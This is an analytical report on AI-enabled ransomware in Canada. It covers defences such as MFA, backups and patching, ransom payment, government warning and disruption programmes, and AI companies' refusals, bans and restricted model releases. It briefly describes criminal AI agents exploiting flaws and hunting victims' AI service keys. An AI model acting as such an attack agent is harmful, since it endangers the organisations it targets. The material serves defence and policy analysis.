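If LLMs help criminals write to victims in languages they don't speak, attacks should grow fastest where language used to be an obstacle. S-RM found that the number of victims named on leak sites in East and Southeast Asia rose by 71% in a year, while DLA Piper reported that ransomware cases in English-speaking Australia rose by 27%. Those figures fit the expected pattern, but S-RM attributes the rise in Asia to companies moving their business online faster than they could protect it, and to newer groups looking for easier targets. A stricter test would compare companies of similar size and security in countries with different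 languages.

To separate the effect of AI on the number of attacks from that of ransomware-as-a-service, researchers would need to know how many affiliates each group has. If attacks per affiliate stay the same, recruitment explains the growth in attacks. A rise would make AI a more likely cause, particularly in groups whose chats or account records show that they use it.

Police operations have known dates, so researchers can compare attacks by the targeted group and its rivals in the months before and after. They would have to track affiliates as well as brands, since affiliates who move to another group can cause a jump in its attacks that is unrelated to AI.

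Cryptocurrency prices mainly distort the dollar figures for ransoms. GLOBAL GROUP once demanded 9.5 bitcoin. If the price of bitcoin doubled, the same demand would be twice as large in dollars. Blockchain analysts can estimate total payments by tracing money to wallets they have linked to criminals, and they should report the totals in coins as well as dollars. Their estimates for the latest year tend to start too low because the analysts are still identifying wallets.

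AI companies may have the most informative data. If Anthropic could match some of its banned accounts to ransomware groups, researchers could check whether those groups attacked less after losing access than groups that weren't banned. Even then, a group that kept attacking at the same rate might not have needed AI, or might have quickly switched to another model.

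## Whether basic security measures still work

The Outlook says that regular updates, multi-factor authentication, backups and caution about phishing "continue to help". This claim is hard to dispute, because even a measure that stopped one attack in fifty would help. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also makes the stronger claim that basic practices can significantly reduce the likelihood of a ransomware attack, but it gives no figures.

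The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's later advice is partly more pessimistic. *Frontier artificial intelligence*, its advisory on the most capable models, asks organizations to assume that AI-driven attacks may get past preventive controls and may come faster than software makers can publish patches. Yet the Centre's October 2026 bulletin says that the fundamentals "remain effective". Both can be right, because AI affects some measures much more than others. Faster attacks leave less time to patch, but they don't make an unplugged backup drive any easier to reach.

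### Updates

Software updates fix flaws that the maker knows about. Installing them promptly would have fixed the flaws used by both WannaCry and JADEPUFFER's agent. In 2017, WannaCry infected over 230,000 computers in 150 countries in a day, although Microsoft had released the patch months earlier. JADEPUFFER's agent used a flaw from 2021.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in June that AI reduces the time defenders have to respond, in some cases to hours. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a reduction from "months to hours", but that includes the time needed to find a flaw as well as to work out how to exploit it.

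The table shows how this affects a firm's chance of installing a patch before attackers are ready to use the flaw. The figures come from a simple calculation, which assumes that the software maker announces the flaw and releases the patch at the same moment, and that the firm installs updates at fixed intervals.

| Firm installs updates | Attackers need 5 days | Attackers need 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
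| Every 30 days | 17% | 1% |
| Every 7 days | 71% | 4% |
| Every day | 100% | 25% |

Even daily updates come too late against the faster attackers three times out of four. They are still worth having because they limit the firm's exposure to at most 18 hours, and attackers may not target it in that time. Monthly updates could leave it exposed for almost 30 days.

The Centre now recommends checking for patches daily, scheduling more frequent outages to install them and spending less time testing them first. Less testing is risky for a hospital or a power company, where a faulty update could interrupt an essential service. A small firm that never tested updates loses little by installing them automatically.

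Installing updates promptly doesn't protect against a flaw that has no patch yet. The best additional measure is to expose fewer systems to the internet, which the Centre recommended in both June and October. In the Sophos survey of ransomware victims, 38% of the attacks that began with a software flaw, a stolen login or a guessed password started at an exposed application or system. Of those, 59% used stolen logins and 31% used software flaws. Taking an unneeded application off the internet removes both risks, while patching it only addresses the flaws.

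### Multi-factor authentication

With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Many of S-RM's clients lacked it on remote access, where it mattered most.

Sophos found that 97% of victims whose attack began with stolen logins had MFA "in some capacity". This doesn't prove that MFA is ineffective, because the survey covers only victims and can't show how many organizations avoided an attack because they had MFA. "In some capacity" may also include organizations that had MFA on some accounts, such as their accountants', but not on others, such as an old administrator account.

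The kind of MFA matters more as AI makes fakes harder to notice. With ordinary MFA, an employee who believes a fake login page will type in a password and then the six-digit code, and the criminals can use both on the real site before the code expires. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a passkey or a physical security key, mostly doesn't depend on people noticing the fake. The employee's device checks the site's address and responds only to the real one, so an employee who falls for the fake page has no code to give away.

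Sophos found that 51% of these victims had passkeys. This doesn't necessarily undermine the argument, because Sophos asked about the organization, not the account the attackers used, and the victims had an average of 2.5 kinds of MFA. If a company offers passkeys but also accepts a code sent by email, an attacker can target the code instead.

In October the Centre recommended phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for administrator, remote access and other important accounts. Its frontier AI advisory recommends it for all accounts, which is better but a lot more work.

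Even the best MFA doesn't protect against a help desk that resets a login for a persuasive caller. It also doesn't cover software that has standing permission to read a company's data, as the ConnectWise backup service did. The Centre therefore also advises organizations to review the access they have given outside applications.

### Caution about phishing

According to the Outlook, training can have "a tremendous impact" on common ways attackers get in, such as phishing messages and fake websites. The research is much less encouraging. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) summarizes earlier studies of embedded training, in which employers send staff fake phishing emails and teach those who fall for them. Some studies found that people fell for fewer emails afterward, some found no change, and some found that they fell for more. In recent studies that found an improvement, most participants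 had not read the training material, so they may have learned from the embarrassment of getting caught.

AI also makes the traditional advice to look for bad spelling and odd grammar obsolete. That advice could now do harm if employees conclude that a well-written message is safe.

Even very good training leaves a large company exposed to phishing. Suppose a phishing email reaches 100 employees and each has a 5% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 99.4%. If training cuts each employee's risk to 1%, the chance that at least one falls for it is still 63%.

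BNN Bloomberg's *New era of cybercrime leaves small businesses vulnerable to sophisticated attacks* (2026) describes a case that shows how small the warning signs of fraud may be. Abtron, an eight-person electrical contractor in Stratford, Ontario, lost $36,070 because of one extra letter in an email address. Fraudsters had joined an email conversation with a longtime supplier and asked for payments to go to a different bank account. Abtron made five payments over nearly two months before an email bounced. This was payment fraud, not ransomware, and the article doesn't establish that the fraudsters used AI.

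Requiring staff to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before changing any bank details would probably have stopped the fraud before the first payment. The same kind of rule works for a help desk that gets a call about a lost password. Caution is the weakest of the Outlook's four measures, but it is still useful, mainly because an employee who quickly reports a strange message gives the company a chance to react.

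### Backups

Backups are the measure that AI weakens least, provided the attackers can't reach them. Nova Scotia Power's attackers destroyed backups before anyone noticed them. In its revised ransomware playbook, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends at least two offline copies, possibly another in the cloud, and regular tests, for example every month. It also wants the people who administer the backups to be different from those who run the main systems, so that one stolen administrator login can't destroy both. (A firm with one IT employee can't do that, but it can at least use separate accounts.)

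Restoring systems from backups can still be slow. One public body described in the Outlook recovered most of its services from backups within days, but some systems remained unusable for months and the costs ran into the millions. At another, the intruders stayed inactive on the network for months before they stole anything. Backups made during such a period may contain the intruders' malware, so the Centre advises scanning them and restoring them into an isolated network first.

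The bigger limit is that a backup can't undo a theft. In the Sophos survey, attackers encrypted data without stealing it in 40% of cases, encrypted and stole it in 16%, and demanded money without encrypting anything in 2%. Good backups would therefore deal with most of these attacks. That may be too optimistic for Canada, where the top three groups in 2024 all practised double extortion. Some victims may also not have known that the attackers had copied their files.

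Limiting who can open sensitive files and keeping fewer of them both help prevent data theft. Nova Scotia Power's intruders took customer records from an old copy that should already have been deleted.

### Slowing the intruder down

The Centre's 2026 advice goes well beyond the Outlook's four measures, and most of what it adds is for when someone has already got in. It says employees and programs should have only the access they need. Important systems should be on separate parts of the network, so that someone who breaks into the sales office's computers can't easily move on to payroll. Logs should record unusual logins and changes to access rights, and an intruder shouldn't be able to alter them.

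The October bulletin adds that organizations should decide in advance who can cut off an account, an application or a network, and should practise for incidents that last hours rather than days. Shutting off a system can be expensive, and many employees would rather wait for their boss to call back than risk having to explain why they disconnected the order system over a false alarm.

Detecting an attack helps little without a quick response. In the Sophos survey, 61% of victims said their firewall had detected the attack before the ransomware started. Half of those victims still had their data encrypted, compared with 71% of the small group whose firewall never detected the attack.

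### An attack on a Friday evening

Suppose a firm has 40 employees, one of whom looks after IT. At 18:00 on Friday, an intruder logs in remotely with a stolen password. By 21:00 the intruder has administrator privileges, about as fast as in the faster ARTEX break-ins. The firm's security software detects this and sends an email. The IT employee reads it at 08:00 on Monday, 59 hours later.

An internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second could carry about 2.7 terabytes out of the firm in that time, probably more data than the firm has. The intruder could also encrypt the files on Saturday morning and spend the rest of the weekend attacking another victim.

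| Measure | What it changes before Monday |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant MFA on remote access | The password alone doesn't work, so this attack fails at 18:00 |
| Automatic updates | Nothing at first, but the intruder has fewer flaws to use for gaining privileges |
| Limited access | The stolen account can open little, and 21:00 may become Saturday or never |
| Separated systems | The intruder reaches part of the network, unless the administrator login works everywhere |
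| Offline backup | The theft goes ahead, but the firm can rebuild |
| Automatic isolation | The software disables the account soon after 21:00 |
| Logs and email alerts | Nothing, although the logs help on Monday |
| Staff training | Nothing, because the intruder already has the password |

Automatic isolation is the hardest of these to get right. If the software cuts the intruder off at 21:10, after ten minutes of copying, the intruder will already have about 7.5 gigabytes. That is a tiny fraction of 2.7 terabytes, but it could still include the whole customer list.

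The Centre writes in its playbook that AI could isolate infected computers within seconds, but also that no high-impact automated decision should happen without human review. The firm has nobody on duty to do that review at 21:10 on a Friday. A reasonable compromise is to let the software take small, reversible steps on its own, such as disabling one account or disconnecting one laptop, and to require a person's approval for anything that would shut down the business. The firm could also pay an outside service to watch its systems at night, with written permission to act without phoning first.

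For the first few hours after an attack, the Centre advises a firm to assume that the intruder is still on the network and may be reading its email, so staff should communicate some other way. The firm should disconnect the infected systems, turn off remote access, and reset passwords, except any it needs to restore the backups.

A hacked firm should also call in specialists, who may be busy. A Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity companies, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), found that most had seen dramatic increases in breaches in October 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. However, Sophos and Huntress saw about as many incidents as a year earlier, and Rapid7 saw more incidents but no more severe ones. A firm that already has a contract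 with a specialist probably has a better chance of getting help than one that starts looking after an attack.

### What a small firm should do first

One objection is that small firms can't take all these measures, and Rajiv Gupta, the head of the Cyber Centre, partly agrees. "Many small businesses have a single IT person," he said in the Canadian Press story that CFJC Today carried, adding that this person has to handle security too. Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the Canadian Press that small companies lack the expertise and resources for the defences larger ones have.

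The Sophos survey supports them, though its smallest firms had at least 100 employees. Firms with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for those with more than 3,000. But money doesn't always prevent staff shortages, which about 40% of the largest organizations blamed, compared with 43% of the smallest.

Some of the official advice is plainly not meant for a firm with one IT employee. The frontier AI advisory recommends redesigning the network so that it trusts no user or device by default, detecting unusual behaviour automatically and adding AI-based defences. Australia's government, however, told its own agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves and should fix neglected basics instead, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

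Michael Klein's *Blueprint Basics* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Security and Technology, starts with turning on multi-factor authentication for the business's email, which takes about five minutes. Email comes first because anyone who controls it can reset the passwords of most other accounts. Klein then asks the owner to write down where the data is, who can open it and how to set up a new device. The institute's full list for small and medium-sized firms has 40 safeguards, which is a lot for one person.

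A sensible order puts cheap measures that work while everyone is asleep at the top:

1. **MFA on email, remote access and administrator accounts.** It would have stopped the Friday attack at the start. Passkeys are best, but an authenticator app is far better than a password alone.
2. **An offline backup that someone has tried to restore.** If everything else fails, this decides whether the firm can reopen without paying.
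3. **Automatic updates, and fewer systems on the internet.** Both need little attention once they are set up.
4. **No administrator rights on everyday accounts.** This costs nothing except some complaints.
5. **A page with phone numbers and permissions.** It should name who can disconnect what, and whom to call, and it should be on paper.

Around-the-clock monitoring would come next, and a small firm will almost certainly have to buy it from a managed service provider, a company that runs other firms' IT. These providers are attractive targets because one break-in can give attackers access to many customers, so the firm should ask its provider about the first four items too.

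The objection is right about the full list, but a single IT employee could probably do the first four measures within a few weeks. Old software that doesn't support MFA or breaks when it updates would take longer.

### Whether to pay

The Outlook warns that payment doesn't guarantee that criminals will unlock systems or return data. In its playbook, the Centre leaves the decision to the victim but advises contacting the police before considering payment. Paying may break laws on sanctions, terrorism or money laundering, and it finances further attacks. The criminals may also demand more money later.

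Victims who pay for a key usually recover some data, since very few organizations in the Sophos survey recovered none, whether or not they paid. The survey doesn't show how much the payers recovered. JADEPUFFER's first victim would have recovered nothing by paying, because the key no longer existed. Even victims who agree to pay may have to wait. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that when an American firm agreed to pay, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity.

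A promise to delete stolen data is worth much less to a victim than a decryption key, because the victim can test the key on a few files before paying but can't confirm that every copy of the data is gone.

The education technology company that the Centre describes but doesn't name in the Outlook is almost certainly PowerSchool. Both cases involve millions of people's records, a ransom payment and a second round of extortion with the same data. Criminals stole data from PowerSchool in late December 2024, affecting more than 6,500 school districts and individual schools, according to The Record's *Toronto school district says data not deleted after ransom was paid*. The company paid, received a video that appeared to show the data being deleted and said it believed the incident was contained.

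About four months later, someone sent the Toronto District School Board a ransom demand for the same data, CTV News reported. School boards in Peel and Calgary received demands too, according to Global News' *PowerSchool hack*. PowerSchool told Education Week (2025) that it had thought paying was the best way to keep the data from becoming public, and that there was always a risk the criminals wouldn't delete it. It isn't clear whether the same criminals were behind the second round, but either way the school boards had to deal with new demands after PowerSchool had already paid.

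Paying for a decryption key can make sense for an organization that has no usable backup and would otherwise close, if the payment is legal and the key works on sample files. If an organization pays criminals to delete stolen data, nobody can check that they did.

### Where to report an attack

The Cyber Centre asks victims to report attacks to the local police, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, and the Cyber Centre itself, through its My Cyber Portal or by email. Reporting can help victims directly because the police sometimes have a decryption key for a known type of ransomware. Avast developed its free tool for FunkSec's victims through work with the police.

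A firm that has lost customers' personal information may also have to tell the federal privacy commissioner, as two logistics companies in the Outlook did. All these contacts belong on the sheet of paper with the phone numbers, since the firm may not be able to open its files when it needs to reach them.

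## What governments and AI companies do against it

Small firms can back up their files, but they rely on governments to take down a gang's servers and on AI companies to close its accounts. Many of the measures used by governments and AI companies work best when an attack takes days and needs several people, which is less often true when the attackers use AI.

### Early warning

Ransomware criminals rarely encrypt anything as soon as they break in. They often wait hours or days, according to Clayton Romans, a US cyber security official quoted by SecurityWeek. During that time, the Cyber Centre sends pre-ransomware notifications warning an organization that someone has broken in and that ransomware is likely to follow. The organization can then lock the intruder out before losing any data.

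In its annual report for 2024-2025, the Communications Security Establishment names three sources for these warnings: the Centre's own research on malware and the servers behind it, tips from trusted companies, and a US-led task force on ransomware. In one case, a partner told the Centre that a critical infrastructure organization had the kind of malware that can lead to a ransomware attack. After the Centre reached it outside office hours, the organization quickly disabled accounts and devices.

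The Centre sent 336 notifications to 309 organizations that year. CSE estimates that these notifications may have prevented 74 to 148 ransomware incidents and saved $6 million to $18 million. It says it used "conservative assumptions" and average recovery costs, and cites Statistics Canada's survey. It doesn't show the calculation, but readers can work out part of it by dividing the published numbers.

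| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents prevented | 74 | 148 |
| Share of the 336 notifications | 22% | 44% |
| Total savings | $6 million | $18 million |
| Savings per incident prevented | About $81,000 | About $122,000 |

The share of warnings that stopped an attack is the hardest part to check, because an organization that removes an intruder never learns what the intruder would have done next. Some organizations would also have noticed the break-in without a warning. The savings per incident seem modest for ransomware, since Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) left out downtime, legal fees and damage to reputation. The true savings could therefore be higher or lower than the range. In the news release about the Outlook, CSE gave only the top of the range, "up to $18 million", and presented it as a result rather than an estimate.

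The equivalent US programme's 4,300 warnings had saved victims over 9 billion US dollars by August 2025, according to figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive. That is about 2.1 million US dollars per warning, compared with about 54,000 Canadian dollars in Canada's highest estimate. The US figure includes operational disruption and litigation, but much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about what would have happened without the warnings.

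In 2025-2026 the Cyber Centre sent 67 notifications, a fall of 80%. In its annual report, Communications Security Establishment Canada explains the fall only by saying that its intelligence partnerships are "constantly evolving", so the scope of the notifications "may fluctuate". It doesn't say which partnership changed or how.

Canada may have sent fewer warnings because it lost information from the United States. David Stern, the only employee who sent the American warnings, resigned on 19 December 2025 rather than accept a forced transfer. The American programme relied on private researchers who trusted Stern, and it had warned at least 60 foreign governments. The US agency says the programme continues. But Stern left almost nine months into the Canadian reporting year. At the previous year's pace, the Centre would have sent about 240 warnings by then, so his resignation alone can't account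 for the fall. The US agency had also been losing other staff, which could have reduced tips before he resigned.

The criminals may also have changed their methods. The Centre's research tracks malware, so it could easily miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. The Centre may have tightened its criteria for sending a notification, or CSE's operations against ransomware groups may have left fewer intrusions to warn about. CSE's publications don't show which of these explanations is correct.

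A fast AI agent would make any such warning harder to deliver. Suppose one breaks in at 01:00 and has administrator access by 04:00, as in the fastest ARTEX cases. Within those three hours, someone has to spot the intrusion and tell the Cyber Centre, the Centre has to work out whose computer it is, and an employee of the victim has to answer the phone. Most small firms have nobody to take a call at that hour. CSE has people on duty at night, and its operations centre alerted the Cyber Centre to 121 incidents outside office hours in 2025-2026, up from 94 the year before.

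But AI doesn't remove the delay in every attack. A broker who uses AI to find a way into a network still has to find a buyer for that access, which may leave days to warn the victim. AI agents can also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so outsiders may notice them sooner.

Warnings about unpatched flaws can arrive before anyone breaks in, so their usefulness doesn't depend on the intruder's speed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Notification System* describes a free service that automatically sends organizations of any size these warnings, along with alerts about infections and break-ins. The service sent more than 97,000 alerts in 2025-2026, but only 1,363 organizations subscribed. Even if all of them were businesses, they would make up less than 1% of the roughly 208,500 businesses that Statistics Canada's survey represents.

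All these services depend on companies sharing what they see. In the United States, associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew the law on sharing such information for another ten years, and they say AI threats make the renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

### Attacking the attackers

Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) can also attack the criminals' systems. In 2024-2025 it set up a campaign against the ten ransomware groups that did the most harm to Canada and its allies. CSE reports that the following year it acted against ten such groups at the same time and made parts of their infrastructure unusable, but it doesn't name the groups.

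The most detailed example is CSE's operation against a RaaS group that it holds responsible for more than 25 incidents in Canadian transportation, health care, pharmaceuticals and business. CSE worked with police and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It disabled the group's infrastructure and deleted a large amount of stolen data that was for sale on the dark web. This protects victims better than a criminal's promise to delete the data, although the group or a buyer may have kept another copy.

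Such operations need the approval of the Minister of National Defence and the consent of the Minister of Foreign Affairs. CSE may not direct them at Canadians anywhere or at anyone in Canada, so the police would handle a ransomware affiliate in Montreal.

In *The Communications Security Establishment turns 80*, Wark (2026) notes that the agency has become more willing to describe its active operations. But it still gives no names or dates for its operations against ransomware groups, so nobody outside government can compare a group's attacks before and after an operation.

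It is therefore unknown how long the effects last. Ransomware groups have often survived under other names, as Hunters International and BlackLock probably did. A new name can make it harder to recruit affiliates, who have to decide whether to trust it, and GLOBAL GROUP, BlackLock's probable new name, seems to have attracted few. Suppose a group attacks two Canadian organizations a month and needs three months to recover from an operation. The operation prevents six attacks if the affiliates wait, but perhaps none if they join a rival the same week.

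AI probably shortens the recovery, because a model can help criminals rebuild a website, a control panel or a piece of malware within days. It helps much less with restoring trust between them. Turning affiliates and developers against each other might therefore have longer-lasting effects than only breaking servers. CSE has worked to weaken trust between leaders and followers in violent extremist groups, but it doesn't mention using a similar tactic in its accounts of operations against ransomware groups.

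A campaign against the ten biggest groups makes sense while a few groups still account for many of the attacks. It would do little against large numbers of people like JADEPUFFER's operator, who apparently needed only a few servers and an AI model. CSE could disable those servers too, but each operation would still need two ministers' signatures and would prevent far fewer attacks.

### Reporting duties and ransom payments

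Bill C-8, Canada's new law on the security of critical infrastructure, passed in June 2026, four years after the government first proposed most of it. Its changes to telecommunications law took effect at once, while the other half, the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, will come in gradually (Government of Canada, 2026). That Act contains the reporting duties, which start on dates that the cabinet sets by order. Gratton (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-8*, expects many practical details to follow in regulations.

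Byron Holland, the president of CIRA, complained in October that threats, including AI-enabled attacks, had kept changing during the debate over the law. The title of his article, Holland (2026), *Cybersecurity legislation has passed. Now the real work begins*, fairly summarizes the law's status.

BLG's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's guide updated after the bill passed, explains that the designated companies will have to run a cyber security programme, manage the risks from their suppliers and report incidents to CSE within 72 hours. Fines can reach 15 million dollars per violation per day. The cabinet can also give a company confidential orders without consulting it first. Against fast attacks, that power could help get banks to close a dangerous flaw within hours, but an order written without the bank's engineers could also break something.

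The Act covers federally regulated companies in finance, telecommunications, energy and transportation. It does not cover hospitals, school boards or most small businesses, so many of the organizations that ransomware criminals target would still report attacks only voluntarily or when another law, such as privacy law, required it.

A report filed after 72 hours comes too late to stop an intruder who needed three hours, but it can help the next target and should improve the statistics. The Cyber Centre will have to publish compulsory reports separately from voluntary ones, or its chart will appear to show a jump in attacks when the duty begins. None of the duties on BLG's list requires a company to report whether the attackers used AI. The regulations could add this requirement, as long as companies can answer "unknown".

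Canada has no general ban on ransom payments, and BLG's list includes nothing about them. A payment can still be illegal because of who receives it, as Nova Scotia Power believed in its own case. The United Kingdom plans to ban payments by schools, councils and hospitals, which the Cabinet Office announced on 3 December 2026 in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that the ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure.

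| | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law passed, with duties to start on dates the cabinet sets | Plan announced, with a law still to come |
| Who must report | Designated companies in four sectors | Medium and large organizations |
| What they report | Cyber security incidents | Ransomware attacks |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, then again after 28 days |
| Ransom payments | No general ban | Ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure |

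Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the British government has dropped the part of its original plan that would have required every victim to report attacks and get a licence before paying. Victims outside the ban will now only have to disclose a payment afterwards. This loses a chance to help victims such as JADEPUFFER's first, because an official who sees many cases could tell them that a particular group never returns the files.

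The argument for a ban on ransom payments is that criminals have less reason to attack an organization that can't pay. This applies however the criminals got in, with or without AI. But AI makes it harder to remove the profit. Suppose an attack costs the criminals $20,000 and the average ransom is $300,000. They break even if one victim in 15 pays. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, one in 150 is enough. So as attacks get cheaper, ransomware can stay profitable with fewer payments from victims who break the ban or aren't covered by it.

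Criminals who have a choice would presumably still prefer companies that can pay, so the ban might protect British hospitals partly by sending attackers to private firms or to Canada. It also hurts any hospital that has no working backup when an attacker doesn't know about the ban or doesn't care. Canada could reasonably wait to see what happens in Britain before copying the ban. It has less reason to wait on reporting requirements, since the British plan covers many organizations that Bill C-8 leaves out.

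### Refusals, bans and shared traces

AI companies can act earlier than governments because they receive the requests that criminals send to their models. The companies train the models to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts for misuse and ban the users they catch.

AI models' refusals seem to slow people down more than they stop them. This was the case in RAND's trial, though its participants were doing permitted research. A security tester and a criminal may make the same request, so a model that refuses more requests hinders both.

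AI companies usually ban criminals after some of the damage is done. Anthropic banned the person who extorted 17 organizations after about a month of attacks. Anyone it bans can try again with a new account or another company's model. Criminals can also use a stolen key to somebody else's account, which at first makes them look like an existing customer to the AI company. JADEPUFFER's agent searched its victim's server for keys to AI services.

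Companies can make bans more useful by sharing indicators, the technical traces of an attack, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. After the extortion case, Anthropic passed indicators to the authorities. File fingerprints become less useful if an AI model writes new code for each victim, because one file's fingerprint won't match the next. Servers and contact details change less often, and Sysdig connected JADEPUFFER's two attacks through a reused contact address.

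### Project Glasswing

A company can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave them access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says it takes part, but does not say what it does in the programme or whether its staff have used the model.

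The idea is to let defenders find and fix flaws before criminals have a tool that can find the same ones. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organization Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws, which is what defenders need, was less clear.

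The exclusive period lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so criminals did not get all the capabilities the partners had. Still, two months is little time for a software maker to find a flaw, write a patch and persuade its customers to install it.

Most Canadian organizations can benefit only through that last step. A hospital doesn't need access to Mythos if its software makers have it, but it does need to install the patches they send. If it doesn't, the project could make it less safe for a while, because attackers can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. The number of patches was growing before Glasswing began. In the year to March 2026, the Cyber Centre published 995 security advisories, 28% more than two years earlier.

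### Models that no company controls

All these measures apply only to models that a company runs on its own computers, which is their main limit. Anyone can download an openly released model and use it privately. The developer then can't refuse requests, ban the user's account or give records to the police, and the user can retrain the model to refuse less. Such models were already good enough to write PromptLock's code in 2025.

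Tools spread in the same way. A government could disable a server that runs ARTEX, but neither the government nor the developer can recall copies of the tool.

Openly released models have usually been some months behind the best commercial ones, so restrictions can delay criminals from getting a given ability but not keep it from them permanently. The delay is valuable if defenders use it. It matters most for abilities that only the newest models have, but JADEPUFFER's agent succeeded with old flaws and default passwords.

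Rajiv Gupta, the head of the Cyber Centre, says organizations can use the same AI models to identify risks earlier and respond faster. The Centre also suggests building AI into software development so that programmers catch flaws before release. Defenders can give a model their complete source code, test their own systems openly and fix a flaw once for every customer, while an outside attacker often has to work from partial information and avoid attention.

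This reply is convincing for a large software company but much less so for a firm whose one IT employee is three months behind on updates. That employee can use a model to identify the exposed computers in a few minutes, but somebody still has to take the order system offline to patch it, or find the money to replace a machine whose maker stopped issuing patches years ago.
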